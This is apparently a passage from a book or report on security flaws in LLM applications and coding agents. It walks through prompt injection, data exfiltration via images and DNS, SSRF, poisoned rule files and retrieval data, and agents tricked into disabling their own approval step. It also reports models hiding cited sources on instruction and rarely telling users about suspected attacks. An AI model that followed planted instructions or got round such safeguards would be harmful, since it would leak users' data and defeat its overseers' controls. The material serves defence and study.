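MCP servers often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't send them anything directly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain how an attacker can reach such a server through a model. The developer gives a coding assistant connected to the server a file containing an instruction planted by the attacker, then asks for a list of their storage folders in Amazon's cloud. The model writes the right command but adds the attacker's command to the end, and the server runs both with its own privileges.

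Here the model has to be misled, since the developer asked only for a list. But the command injection happens in the server, and would also happen if the developer had pasted in the text by hand. *CVE-2025-5277*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the attack as starting from a crafted prompt. The GCVE record classes the flaw as command injection and lists only versions of the server before 1.3.0 as affected, which suggests that the remedy lies in the server rather than in the prompt or the model. Snyk rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10.

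The usual fix for command injection is to start the intended program directly and pass it a list of arguments, so that no shell interprets them. This confines the model to Amazon's program, but a misled model can still use that program to delete something the developer wanted to keep, because the command is valid.

### Replies that a browser or parser acts on

Some applications only show a model's output on a web page. Even that allows cross-site scripting if the page inserts the output unchanged.

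Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration of this on the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The attacker's message contained encoded browser code, and the model replied with only the decoded code. The site displayed the reply as live markup, so the browser ran the code, which could read the user's login token and cookies.

The site failed to neutralise the reply, an ordinary bug that would have been just as serious on a page of readers' comments. The model produced the working code, which was not in readable form in the message, so a filter that searched incoming messages for scripts could easily have missed it. The check needs to come after the model, where the page displays the reply.

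Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the DeepSeek case *reflected* cross-site scripting, because the code comes straight back in the same conversation. An attacker who types such a message into their own chat attacks only their own browser. To harm someone else, they must get the text into that person's conversation, perhaps through a pre-filled link or a document the assistant reads.

If the application saves replies, the attacker has an easier task. A support assistant might write a ticket that summarises a customer's complaint. If the summary contains a script and the ticket page doesn't neutralise it, the script runs in the browser of any employee who opens the ticket, and that employee probably has more privileges than the customer. This is *stored* cross-site scripting. In the *DOM-based* kind, a script already on the page inserts the reply with a function that interprets markup. Chat pages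 usually add replies without reloading, so a developer who neutralises text only in the pages the server sends may overlook this route.

If a page needs only plain text, it can display every character literally, and no reply can run as a script. Many chat products also show bold type, lists and links, so they have to allow a few harmless kinds of markup and discard the rest, which is another case for an allow-list.

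The same problem can arise with XML, a format for structured documents that many older business systems use to exchange requests. An XML document can define an abbreviation, and some parsers let the definition refer to a file, then replace the abbreviation with the file's contents. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian imagine an assistant that turns employees' requests into XML for such a system. An attacker gets the model to include a definition that refers to a private file, and the parser copies the file's contents into the request. They constructed this scenario by analogy and did not test it. Parsers that load outside files were a weakness before language models existed. A developer can remove it by switching that feature off, whether a person or a model writes the XML.

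## When every step is valid but the request is not authorised

The fix for the hotel search, like the usual fix for command injection, stops a value from acting as code. That doesn't help when the value is valid, as when the shop's assistant looks up a neighbour's order for a customer. The order number is genuine and the function is permitted, but the tool call doesn't include who asked for the order.

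### Someone else's order

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell a real case that Sumit Shah published in November 2025. A public chatbot picked order numbers out of visitors' messages and passed them to a lookup function. The application did not check whether the visitor had logged in or placed the order. The chatbot gave out the email address on an order, then the delivery address, then the shipping details of several orders at once. The order numbers were predictable and nothing limited the number of requests, so an outsider could have looked up one order after another.

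Web developers call this flaw an *insecure direct object reference*. The application uses an identifier from the visitor to fetch a record without checking that the visitor may see it. On an ordinary website, the attacker changes a number in the page's address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the messages to the chatbot as prompt injection, which stretches the term, because the chatbot looked up orders as the developer had built it to do. A model that followed its instructions perfectly might have given the same answers.

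The security company Tenable published a similar finding in 2026 about Chat AI, a chatbot from Yuma AI that several online shops use. Anyone could see a customer's purchases and shipping address without logging in, by supplying an order number or just the customer's email address. An abusive former partner who knew a customer's email address could have found out where that customer now lived. Tenable's advisory listed no known solution.

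Testing for prompt injection can miss such flaws. In Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness*, a tester describes failing every time they tried to push a client's public chatbot past its boundaries. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first hundred entries of a table. The tester accepted and received a hundred rows of highly sensitive customer data. The client took the chatbot offline the same day.

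All three cases lack an ordinary authorisation check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application search only the records the current user may see, much as query rewriting does for SQL.

An application can also fail to check whether the user asked for anything at all. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which Manifold Security reported in July 2026. The assistant had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity high, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking. The attacker needed an extension in the victim's browser but did not need to write misleading text,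 because the task was one of Anthropic's own.

### An assistant that can fetch any address

The concert-ticket application TicketOracle reproduces a related flaw called *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request to somewhere only the server can reach. Internal services often have weak or no protection because their developers assume outsiders can't connect to them.

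TicketOracle's assistant has one tool, which sends a request to a web address and returns the beginning of the response. The assistant needs it to look up concert prices and venues, but the tool accepts any address. The machine that runs the assistant also runs an administrative interface that lists users with their phone numbers and home addresses, and can delete users and events. The interface accepts connections only from that machine, so a customer's browser can't reach it but the assistant can, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

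The attacker has to know or guess an internal address, which is often possible because developers tend to choose conventional names. The model only copies the address the attacker supplied into a tool call. The tool then fetches it, and the interface responds as it would to an administrator. A check on the argument's format would pass because the argument is a valid web address.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried five attacks. The attacker types the first four into the chat box:

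- find out whether a program is listening on one of the machine's ports, its numbered connection points;
- read the user records;
- delete a user or an event;
- make a similar change at an address that returns an empty response.

The fifth is the planted concert review. The table shows how many of ten trials succeeded for each model. The last column gives the results for the version whose instructions listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

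| Model | Probe a port | Read records | Delete | Delete, empty response | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
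| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. The other five, including Gemini, which never probed a port, deleted a record in every trial when the interface returned a confirmation.

A score of zero doesn't always mean that the model refused. Except where the response was empty, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian counted a success only if the model fetched the address and repeated the result in its reply. Some of gpt-oss-120b's zeros for reading records could therefore come from trials in which it fetched the records but didn't repeat them. A deletion request does its harm once it arrives, whatever the model's reply contains.

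DeepSeek and Qwen followed nearly every instruction typed into the chat box but none in the planted review. gpt-oss-120b never disclosed user records when asked directly, but it followed the planted review in half the trials. A model's record on one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its record on the other. The application was better placed than any model to refuse the typed requests because it had the visitor's login status, which showed that the visitor had never logged in as an administrator.

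### A list the model had to enforce

The stricter instructions stopped every typed attack on every model. The list of permitted addresses was only in the prompt, and the tool would still fetch any address, so the model had to enforce the list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore can't be right that the list catches any other address before the model's reasoning can act on it. An attacker could still try to change which addresses the model believed were on the list, as the planted review did with its fake announcement.

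The planted review succeeded more often on Llama, rising from six successes to ten, though the announcement itself may explain the rise. On gpt-oss-120b, successes fell from five to none, so a developer who had tested only that model would have concluded that the list worked.

Because each set of ten trials shared one conversation, the earlier trials could affect the later ones. When asked repeatedly to probe a port, Claude first explained its limits at length, then gave shorter denials, and by the end replied with little more than a single word. Likewise, a model that has just complied still has that compliance in its context when it receives the next request, so ten out of ten may be closer to one result repeated than to a success rate of 100%. The trials also used models available in April 2026, so the table is better evidence that models differ widely than of how any newer model would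 behave.

The application could have prevented all five attacks without a better model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that the model should name only a concert and ordinary code should build the address. They want administrative interfaces to require a login instead of trusting every request from the same machine. TicketOracle's interface also deleted records in response to the kind of request that web convention reserves for reading, so a tool that appeared only to read data could destroy it.

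### EchoLeak

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian left TicketOracle open on purpose. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats, had several safeguards, but researchers at Aim Labs still found a way to extract data from it. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

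Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but anyone can send those employees an email. An attacker's email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

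Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still requires the employee to use Copilot and the search to retrieve the attacker's email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, assumes only that the victim occasionally uses Copilot in normal work. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by covering many common office topics in one long email.

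Copilot was supposed to search the mailbox, draw on what it found and format its answers, and browsers are supposed to load images. Microsoft had nonetheless anticipated much of this attack. Four protections failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email read like instructions to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link.
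- A browser policy allowed images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft service that would itself fetch an outside address on request.
- Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. The email included an instruction not to mention it, and the model complied.

The link filter and the approved service failed because of conventional bugs, which Microsoft could fix without changing the model. Much like TicketOracle's tool, the approved service would send a request wherever the caller chose. The classifier's task was harder because the email resembled ordinary business correspondence.

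Ravia proposes the term *LLM scope violation* for the central problem, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. On this view, an email from outside the company should not be able to refer to the company's internal information. The term describes the harm well, but a rule based on it would be hard to enforce. An employee may want Copilot to answer a client's email with internal figures, and the email's text can't show whether the employee has agreed to share them.

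The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context. According to Ravia, this included the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The context held much less than everything the employee could open, but the attack selected the most sensitive information in it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft found no affected customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

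Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of attackers turning prompt injection into concrete data theft from a production system, since the only known attackers were the researchers. The general method wasn't new either, as Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. According to Ravia, EchoLeak was new in that it worked on a major product without the user pointing the assistant at a malicious page, and without tight limits on what could leak.

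### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison calls three abilities the "lethal trifecta" when an assistant combines them: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who wants to steal data through an assistant needs all three. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external channel delivers it. An assistant that reads hostile web pages but has no private data can give a wrong answer, but it has no secrets to leak. If an assistant reads hostile email and confidential files but can't send anything out, it may mislead its user but can't leak the files.

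Developers often add these abilities separately, for good reasons, and each looks harmless when they review it alone. A mailbox supplies two at once, because it contains private messages and any stranger can add to it. Willison's example of a single product with all three is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public bug reports that anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes that others could see. Users who connect tools from several suppliers can create the same combination, and no supplier can then prevent it.

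The outward channel is the easiest of the three to overlook. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a developer listing its tools might have concluded that it had no way to communicate. But its answers could contain images, and loading an image sends a request. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes extracting work tickets and internal documents from Rovo, the agent made by the software company Atlassian, despite the controls organisations can set on its web searches.

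The request can also come from the AI provider's servers instead of the victim's computer. In 2025, researchers demonstrated the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained instructions to find sensitive messages and then visit a web address that included their contents. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats it as a demonstration with no known victims.

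Willison's combination concerns theft, and TicketOracle shows two kinds of harm outside it. Deleting a user requires a misled model and a tool that can change something, but no private data or outward channel. The planted review led the assistant to include user records in its reply to an innocent customer who had asked about the concert. The attacker who wrote the review would have needed another channel to receive anything, but the users' phone numbers would still have been disclosed to a stranger.

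### Closing one exit at a time

In September 2026, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of flaws in Agentforce. Agentforce is a product for building agents that work on customer records held by Salesforce, one of the largest suppliers of sales software. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports the details.

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form lets potential customers ask a company to contact them, and puts their answers straight into the company's customer records. An attacker could fill in the form with hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, the instructions could lead it to call its record-query tool for other companies' names and the sizes of their deals. The agent was supposed to have this tool, and the queries were ordinary. Zenity points out that the attacker could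 have asked for any other data the tool could access, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

The attack sent the data out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. The lookup for a name eventually reaches a server that the name's owner controls, so data placed in the name reaches the owner even if no page loads. The attack evaded a Salesforce safeguard meant to remove untrusted web addresses from an agent's output. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished closing the gap in the safeguard on 18 August.

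Attackers could have used the same form a year earlier. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10, that Noma Labs found in Agentforce. That attack also began with instructions hidden in a Web-to-Lead entry. Salesforce's fix that September prevented agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. SalesBleed therefore used the same entry point and bypassed the same kind of restriction on where agents could send data.

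Copilot's history is similar. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attacks on it. Simonovich works for Cato AI Labs, which found EchoLeak under an earlier name. Each attack again began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). In one case, a sandbox failed to block outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. The researchers say "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak (quoted in Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026).

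Willison noticed in 2025 that suppliers usually respond to such reports by blocking the route the data took. This makes sense because a sales agent that can't read enquiries from strangers, or an office assistant that can't read email, loses much of its purpose, whereas few users will miss an image from an unknown website. Blocking a route also works against every wording of the instructions, including those a classifier would miss. But an attacker can still use any route the supplier has overlooked.

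The SalesBleed fix, as Poireault describes it, did not change the agent's permissions, even though an agent handling one new enquiry has no obvious need to know the size of every other customer's deal. Removing the tool altogether would be a poor solution, because an employee might reasonably ask the same agent for those figures. The application would have to vary the agent's access depending on whose request it was carrying out, and allow very little for an enquiry from a stranger.

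## Coding assistants misled by the files they read

A coding assistant connects a language model to a programmer's files. The simplest kind suggests how to complete a line or function. A *coding agent*, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, also searches the project, edits files, and runs commands to build and test the result. Programmers usually keep a project in a *repository*, a folder with a record of every change. Many people can add to a repository, including strangers if the project is public.

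Text in a repository can cause harm in two ways. The agent may act on it immediately, on the programmer's computer or on the machines that build the software. The agent may also write insecure code that a person later ships, and an attacker can then exploit that code like any other bug, without interacting with a model.

### Agents that could edit their own settings

Coding agents normally ask the programmer before running a command. But the settings that control this are often in project files that the agent can edit.

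In 2025, Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change project files directly on disk without approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the researcher who found the flaw, explains that these files included the agent's own settings. A planted instruction could therefore lead the agent to switch off its approval step and run an attacker's commands without asking.

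MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official CVE record for this flaw (CVE-2025-53773), rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and classes it as command injection. That label describes the cause poorly. It would suit the flaw in the MCP server for Amazon's cloud, where a shell treated part of a value as a second command. Here the agent made a valid change to a valid settings file, so neutralising special characters would not have prevented it. The record lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with a fix in version 17.14.12, although the post is about VS Code, a separate product.

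Cursor, the coding assistant that Invariant Labs used to demonstrate tool poisoning, had a narrower gap. It asked for approval before editing an existing *dotfile* (a file, often for settings, whose name begins with a dot) but not before creating a new one. One such file lists the MCP servers for Cursor to start, and starting a server means running a command. If a project didn't have this file yet, a misled agent could create it and so run an attacker's code without the user's approval. MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) gives the flaw (CVE-2025-54135) a severity of 8.6 and lists version 1.3.9 as the fix. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw was discovered by Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak.

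Both attacks needed a misled model, but the developers of the two products had also let the agent change the file that was supposed to restrict it. VS Code now has an approval step for edits to sensitive files. Its documentation warns that this step isn't guaranteed to prevent changes made by commands and other tools, and that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass it. An agent with permission to run shell commands may be able to change a file without the editing tool.

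A configuration file can also run an attacker's code without misleading the model. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched when the article appeared in September. Git, the program that manages most repositories, can run a command named in a repository's configuration. Coding agents run Git when they start, to find out what has changed in the project, so opening a folder prepared by an attacker was enough to run the attacker's command.

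*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Manifold Security, which found the flaws: "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." In Claude Code, the command ran before the user had answered the prompt about trusting the folder. As with AutoJack, a model that resisted every injection would have been just as exposed.

### From a bug report to a published release

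Cline is a coding agent that programmers install from public software libraries. In December 2025 its developers set up an automatic workflow in which Claude read and sorted new *issues*, the public bug reports and requests that any GitHub user can post on a project's page. The workflow also let Claude run shell commands, so instructions in an issue's title could lead Claude to run a stranger's commands on the machine hosting the workflow.

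The issue-sorting workflow could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of saved files that speeds up later runs, with the workflow that published new versions every night. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker who ran code in the first workflow could tamper with the cache and so run code in the second, which had access to the publishing credentials. A reviewer who checked only the first workflow's permissions could easily have approved it.

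The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. A management page they checked showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked.

On 17 February someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, the agent whose memory Check Point Research showed could be slowly corrupted. The altered version was available for about eight hours. According to one report in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the package had around 90,000 downloads a week. Cline found no other unauthorised releases and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

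This was a real intrusion, unlike EchoLeak, where the only known attackers were researchers. Exactly how the intruder got the token is less certain. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the repository. Cline says the issue-sorting workflow was the cause, but does not identify the issue that carried the instructions or describe what the intruder did with them.

Cline removed the workflow, stopped using caches wherever publishing credentials are present, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. None of these changes depends on the model resisting an injection. Cline itself says that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". David C recommends this kind of pessimistic estimate, which would have been accurate in this case.

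### Rule files that recommend insecure code

Many coding agents start every session by loading a *rule file*, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for other agents. The file describes a project's conventions in plain English, and the agent treats it as trusted guidance. Anyone who can get a change to this file accepted can give the agent instructions without changing the programmer's request.

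A rule file may contain characters that an editor doesn't display, so a reviewer can approve text that differs from what the model receives. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an attack called RAG-Pull that uses such characters, in code repositories or users' queries, to steer an assistant's search towards malicious code. An attacker may not need hidden characters, though, because bad advice can look like a sensible convention.

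In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested that possibility. They wrote rule files that described safety checks as clutter, claiming that another part of the program had already checked the data. One version recommended leaving the checks out and another required it. The files avoided words such as "security" and "attack", so a keyword filter would have passed them. Three agents then completed 36 pieces of real C and C++ code with each version of the file and without any file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

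The share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 204 comparisons of the same task with and without a file, the security result differed in 30. The code was secure only without the file in 15 of those and only with it in the other 15, as chance would produce. Each agent attempted each task only once per version, and a difference of fewer than six tasks could not be distinguished from chance. The experiment might therefore have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

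The agents differed more in what they told the programmer. Claude Code mentioned the rule file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra safety checks because of the rule file and warned that this could cause a crash. Qwen and DeepSeek rarely mentioned the file outside their private reasoning. Their reasoning called the file an attack in 18 sessions, but only four of the final messages in those sessions named it.

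Flagging the file as suspicious did not reliably keep the code secure. In one session, DeepSeek described the file in its reasoning as an adversarial instruction and planned to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code. It had written secure code without the file, though with only one attempt under each condition, the difference may be coincidence.

### Renamed variables

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make an assistant write insecure code just by renaming things in the existing code, such as variables and functions, without giving the assistant any instruction or advice. The renamed program runs exactly as before, but the names are part of the model's context and suggest what sort of program it is completing.

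In a demonstration on GitHub Copilot, the researchers renamed one variable in a small web application. When a programmer then asked for a feature to search the database, Copilot wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection. With the original name, it had written a safe version. The result held in repeated sessions and when the researchers moved the variable to another file. GitHub had fixed this particular case by the time the study appeared.

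The wider test covered GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and six open-weight models. The researchers gave each model three solved problems as context and asked it to write a short Python function in the same style for another problem from the same collection. They altered names in the context and checked the new function with automatic tests. On two collections of ordinary programming problems, the attack turned a correct answer into a faulty one in 83.67% of cases on average.

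The attacker's goal was harder on a third collection, designed to test security, because the new code had to pass every functional test and fail at least one security test. The average attack success rate was 52.26%, with 40% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4.1, counting only tasks where the model had succeeded before the attack. Without any attack, the models passed only 36 to 52% of this collection, though some of the failures may have been code that didn't work rather than code that was insecure.

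The researchers could try many sets of names for each task and needed only one to work, so these high rates don't mean that renaming a variable usually causes a vulnerability. In the security test they made roughly 3,000 to 6,000 queries per attack on average, depending on the model. The attacker also needs permission to change the shared code, and a close enough copy of the victim's setup to search for names that work there. Someone with that permission could try to add a vulnerability directly, but with renaming, a reviewer sees a harmless change and the vulnerable code arrives later under a colleague's name.

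Filters that look for commands to the model miss this attack because the repository contains only working code. Vulnerability scanners find nothing in that code either, because the flaw first appears in the assistant's output. In the cases the researchers examined, the flaw was a missing check, such as a failure to validate a web address, which is harder for scanners and human reviewers to notice than suspicious code. Even after the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of the attack to help them resist it, it still succeeded more than 87% of the time.

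Better separation of roles might not help much, because the programmer wants the new code to fit the old, so the model can't treat the old code as irrelevant. The model also does what the programmer asked, apart from omitting the check, so the attack barely fits the usual definition of prompt injection. Štorek and colleagues examined seven major coding assistants and found that all of them gathered code from the project automatically, and none let the programmer view or limit what they gathered. Labelling each passage with its author would at least show where the context came from.

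The models tested in *XOXO* are now old, and each wrote only a single function. *NameTrap* (2026) tests the same idea on six coding agents and ten models. It again changes names without adding instructions, and it compares this method with random renaming.

### Poisoned examples and documentation

Some assistants also search a separate collection of code and documentation, and add the best matches to the context. These collections often include material from public repositories and datasets, to which an attacker can contribute. Gadey and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ImportSnare, in which poisoned documentation leads the assistant to recommend a software package that the attacker controls. The new code may then be unsafe only because it imports that package.

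Gadey and colleagues' own attack, CodePoisonRAG, targets the code itself. The attacker guesses what programmers will ask for, such as a function that downloads a log file, and publishes an example that works but lacks a necessary safety check. The attacker also adds a comment that falsely describes the code as safe. The researchers added 85 of these examples to a collection of 12,053 harmless ones, so 0.7% of the entries were poisoned. They then tested 85 requests, each matching one poisoned example, and the search returned that example in its top three results every time.

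The table shows how often the model then wrote code with the weakness the attacker chose. In the last column, the assistant also used CodeGuarder, a defence that adds relevant security advice to the context.

| Model | Poisoned example | Poisoned example, with security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

When the researchers replaced the poisoned examples with safe versions, Code Llama still wrote the weakness in 25 of 85 cases (29%), so the poison roughly tripled a rate that was already high. Removing the false comments only reduced the attack's successes on Code Llama from 79 to 77. A defence that stripped comments from the examples, or searched them for suspicious claims, would therefore have left nearly all of the effect in place.

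All three models are small by current standards, Code Llama is several years old, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. Another language model judged whether each answer was vulnerable. It found the weakness in 80% of Qwen's answers, while a second judge found it in all of them. The requests were ones the attacker had anticipated; on 50 unrelated tasks, the attack succeeded six times. The test also assumes that somebody has already copied the attacker's examples into the collection, which may be the hardest part of the attack.

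*Training-data poisoning* has a similar aim but changes the model's parameters. An attacker plants text in the training data, and the model learns a harmful tendency from it. That tendency affects everyone who uses the model, and removing it may require retraining. CodePoisonRAG and *XOXO* do not change the parameters. Their influence ends when the text leaves the context, so an organisation can remove it by deleting an entry or restoring a name. But one planted file can affect any model that reads it, including a model trained entirely on clean data.

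Deleting the misleading file doesn't repair code the assistant has already written. Once a programmer saves that code, it becomes part of the repository, and the next agent may read it as an example.

### Agents that copy existing flaws

Repositories contain plenty of insecure code that nobody added on purpose. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether current agents copy such code when there is no attacker and there are no misleading instructions.

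In the main experiment, the researchers removed code from a real C or C++ project, at a place that had once contained a memory-safety flaw, and asked an agent to write it again from a short description. They prepared two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. They then built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw. There were 20 pairs, and each agent attempted each version five times.

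All five models, including the newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, produced secure results less often when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. Since the task and its description were identical in both versions, the surrounding code must account for the difference. However, the researchers chose tasks with a known flaw and similar code nearby, so the drop on ordinary programming work may well be smaller.

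In a second experiment, three agents had to write a new web application in a folder next to unrelated applications. They didn't need to read those applications, whereas the C and C++ projects required them to understand the surrounding code. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours whose flaws couldn't occur in the new application made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general.

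By contrast, the rule files, which told agents outright to omit checks, had no consistent effect. Examples may influence agents more than instructions do. But Sun and colleagues compared insecure surroundings with secure ones, while Santos de Moura and colleagues compared a malicious file with no file, so part of the larger gap that Sun and colleagues found could come from secure examples helping the agents. The models and tasks also differed. An experiment that put both kinds of text into the same repository could show whether examples have more influence.

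The programmer's instructions changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ projects, when the five agents were told to follow the project's style, an ordinary request, their code was secure 39 to 55 percentage points more often if similar code nearby was secure than if it was insecure. Warning them not to carry over bugs, or reminding them to write secure code, narrowed the gaps to between 11 and 32 points. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure in every attempt when the nearby code was secure, but in only 68% of attempts when it wasn't. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure nearby code, as though the agents had relied less on all existing code rather than just the insecure parts.

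The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Such explanations are weak evidence of what a model computed, but here they agree with the controlled comparison. The agents' failure to apply what they knew resembles the knowledge–action gap that Dong and colleagues found with injected instructions.

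Programmers seldom learned that the code might be vulnerable unless they asked. After writing vulnerable code, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. The other three models never did.

A separate review step after the code is finished is therefore an easy improvement, and Sun and colleagues recommend it. Its usefulness in practice depends partly on how often it raises false alarms, which they didn't measure because they asked for reviews only of code they knew was vulnerable. They also advise developers to fix a repository's existing flaws before giving an agent new work there. Otherwise an agent may copy an old flaw into new code, leaving two examples for the next agent to follow.

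## What separates these flaws from classic injection

Developers have known for decades how to stop a shell from running part of a value as a second command, but they have no comparable fix for a planted job advert that makes a chatbot deny there are any vacancies. Both attacks can begin with the same kind of text in the context. Building the shop's order lookup four ways helps show which of the old remedies still work.

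### One order lookup in four designs

Suppose that Maria is logged in to the shop, and that order 5013 belongs to her neighbour. In the first design there is no model. The software joins whatever Maria types in the order box onto the beginning of a query,

`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_no =`

and sends the finished string to the database. This is the textbook SQL injection. Maria can rewrite the query, and only the permissions of the shop's database account limit what she can do.

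The second design uses a parameterised query:

`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_no = ?`

Now Maria can't change the query, whatever she types. She can still type 5013 and read her neighbour's address.

In the third design, Maria asks a question in English and a model writes the SQL, as in Pedro and colleagues' job marketplace. A placeholder doesn't help in either case, because the model writes the query itself. Maria doesn't need to know SQL, and a polite request for all of last week's orders might be enough to get them. A stranger's gift message could also influence the query if the model reads it first. Unlike a database, the model may refuse a harmful request, but the shop can't rely on it to do so.

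The fourth design returns to the fixed query and lets the model supply only the order number, in a tool call. A misled model can no longer delete a table or list every customer, but it can supply 5013, which is a valid order number. In one respect this is worse than the second design, where only Maria chose the number, because a gift message could influence the choice while Maria is asking about something else.

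The second and fourth designs both lack an ownership check. The developer can add one to the query,

`... WHERE order_no = ? AND customer_id = ?`

and have ordinary code fill in the second value from Maria's login. The database then returns nothing for order 5013, whoever chose the number.

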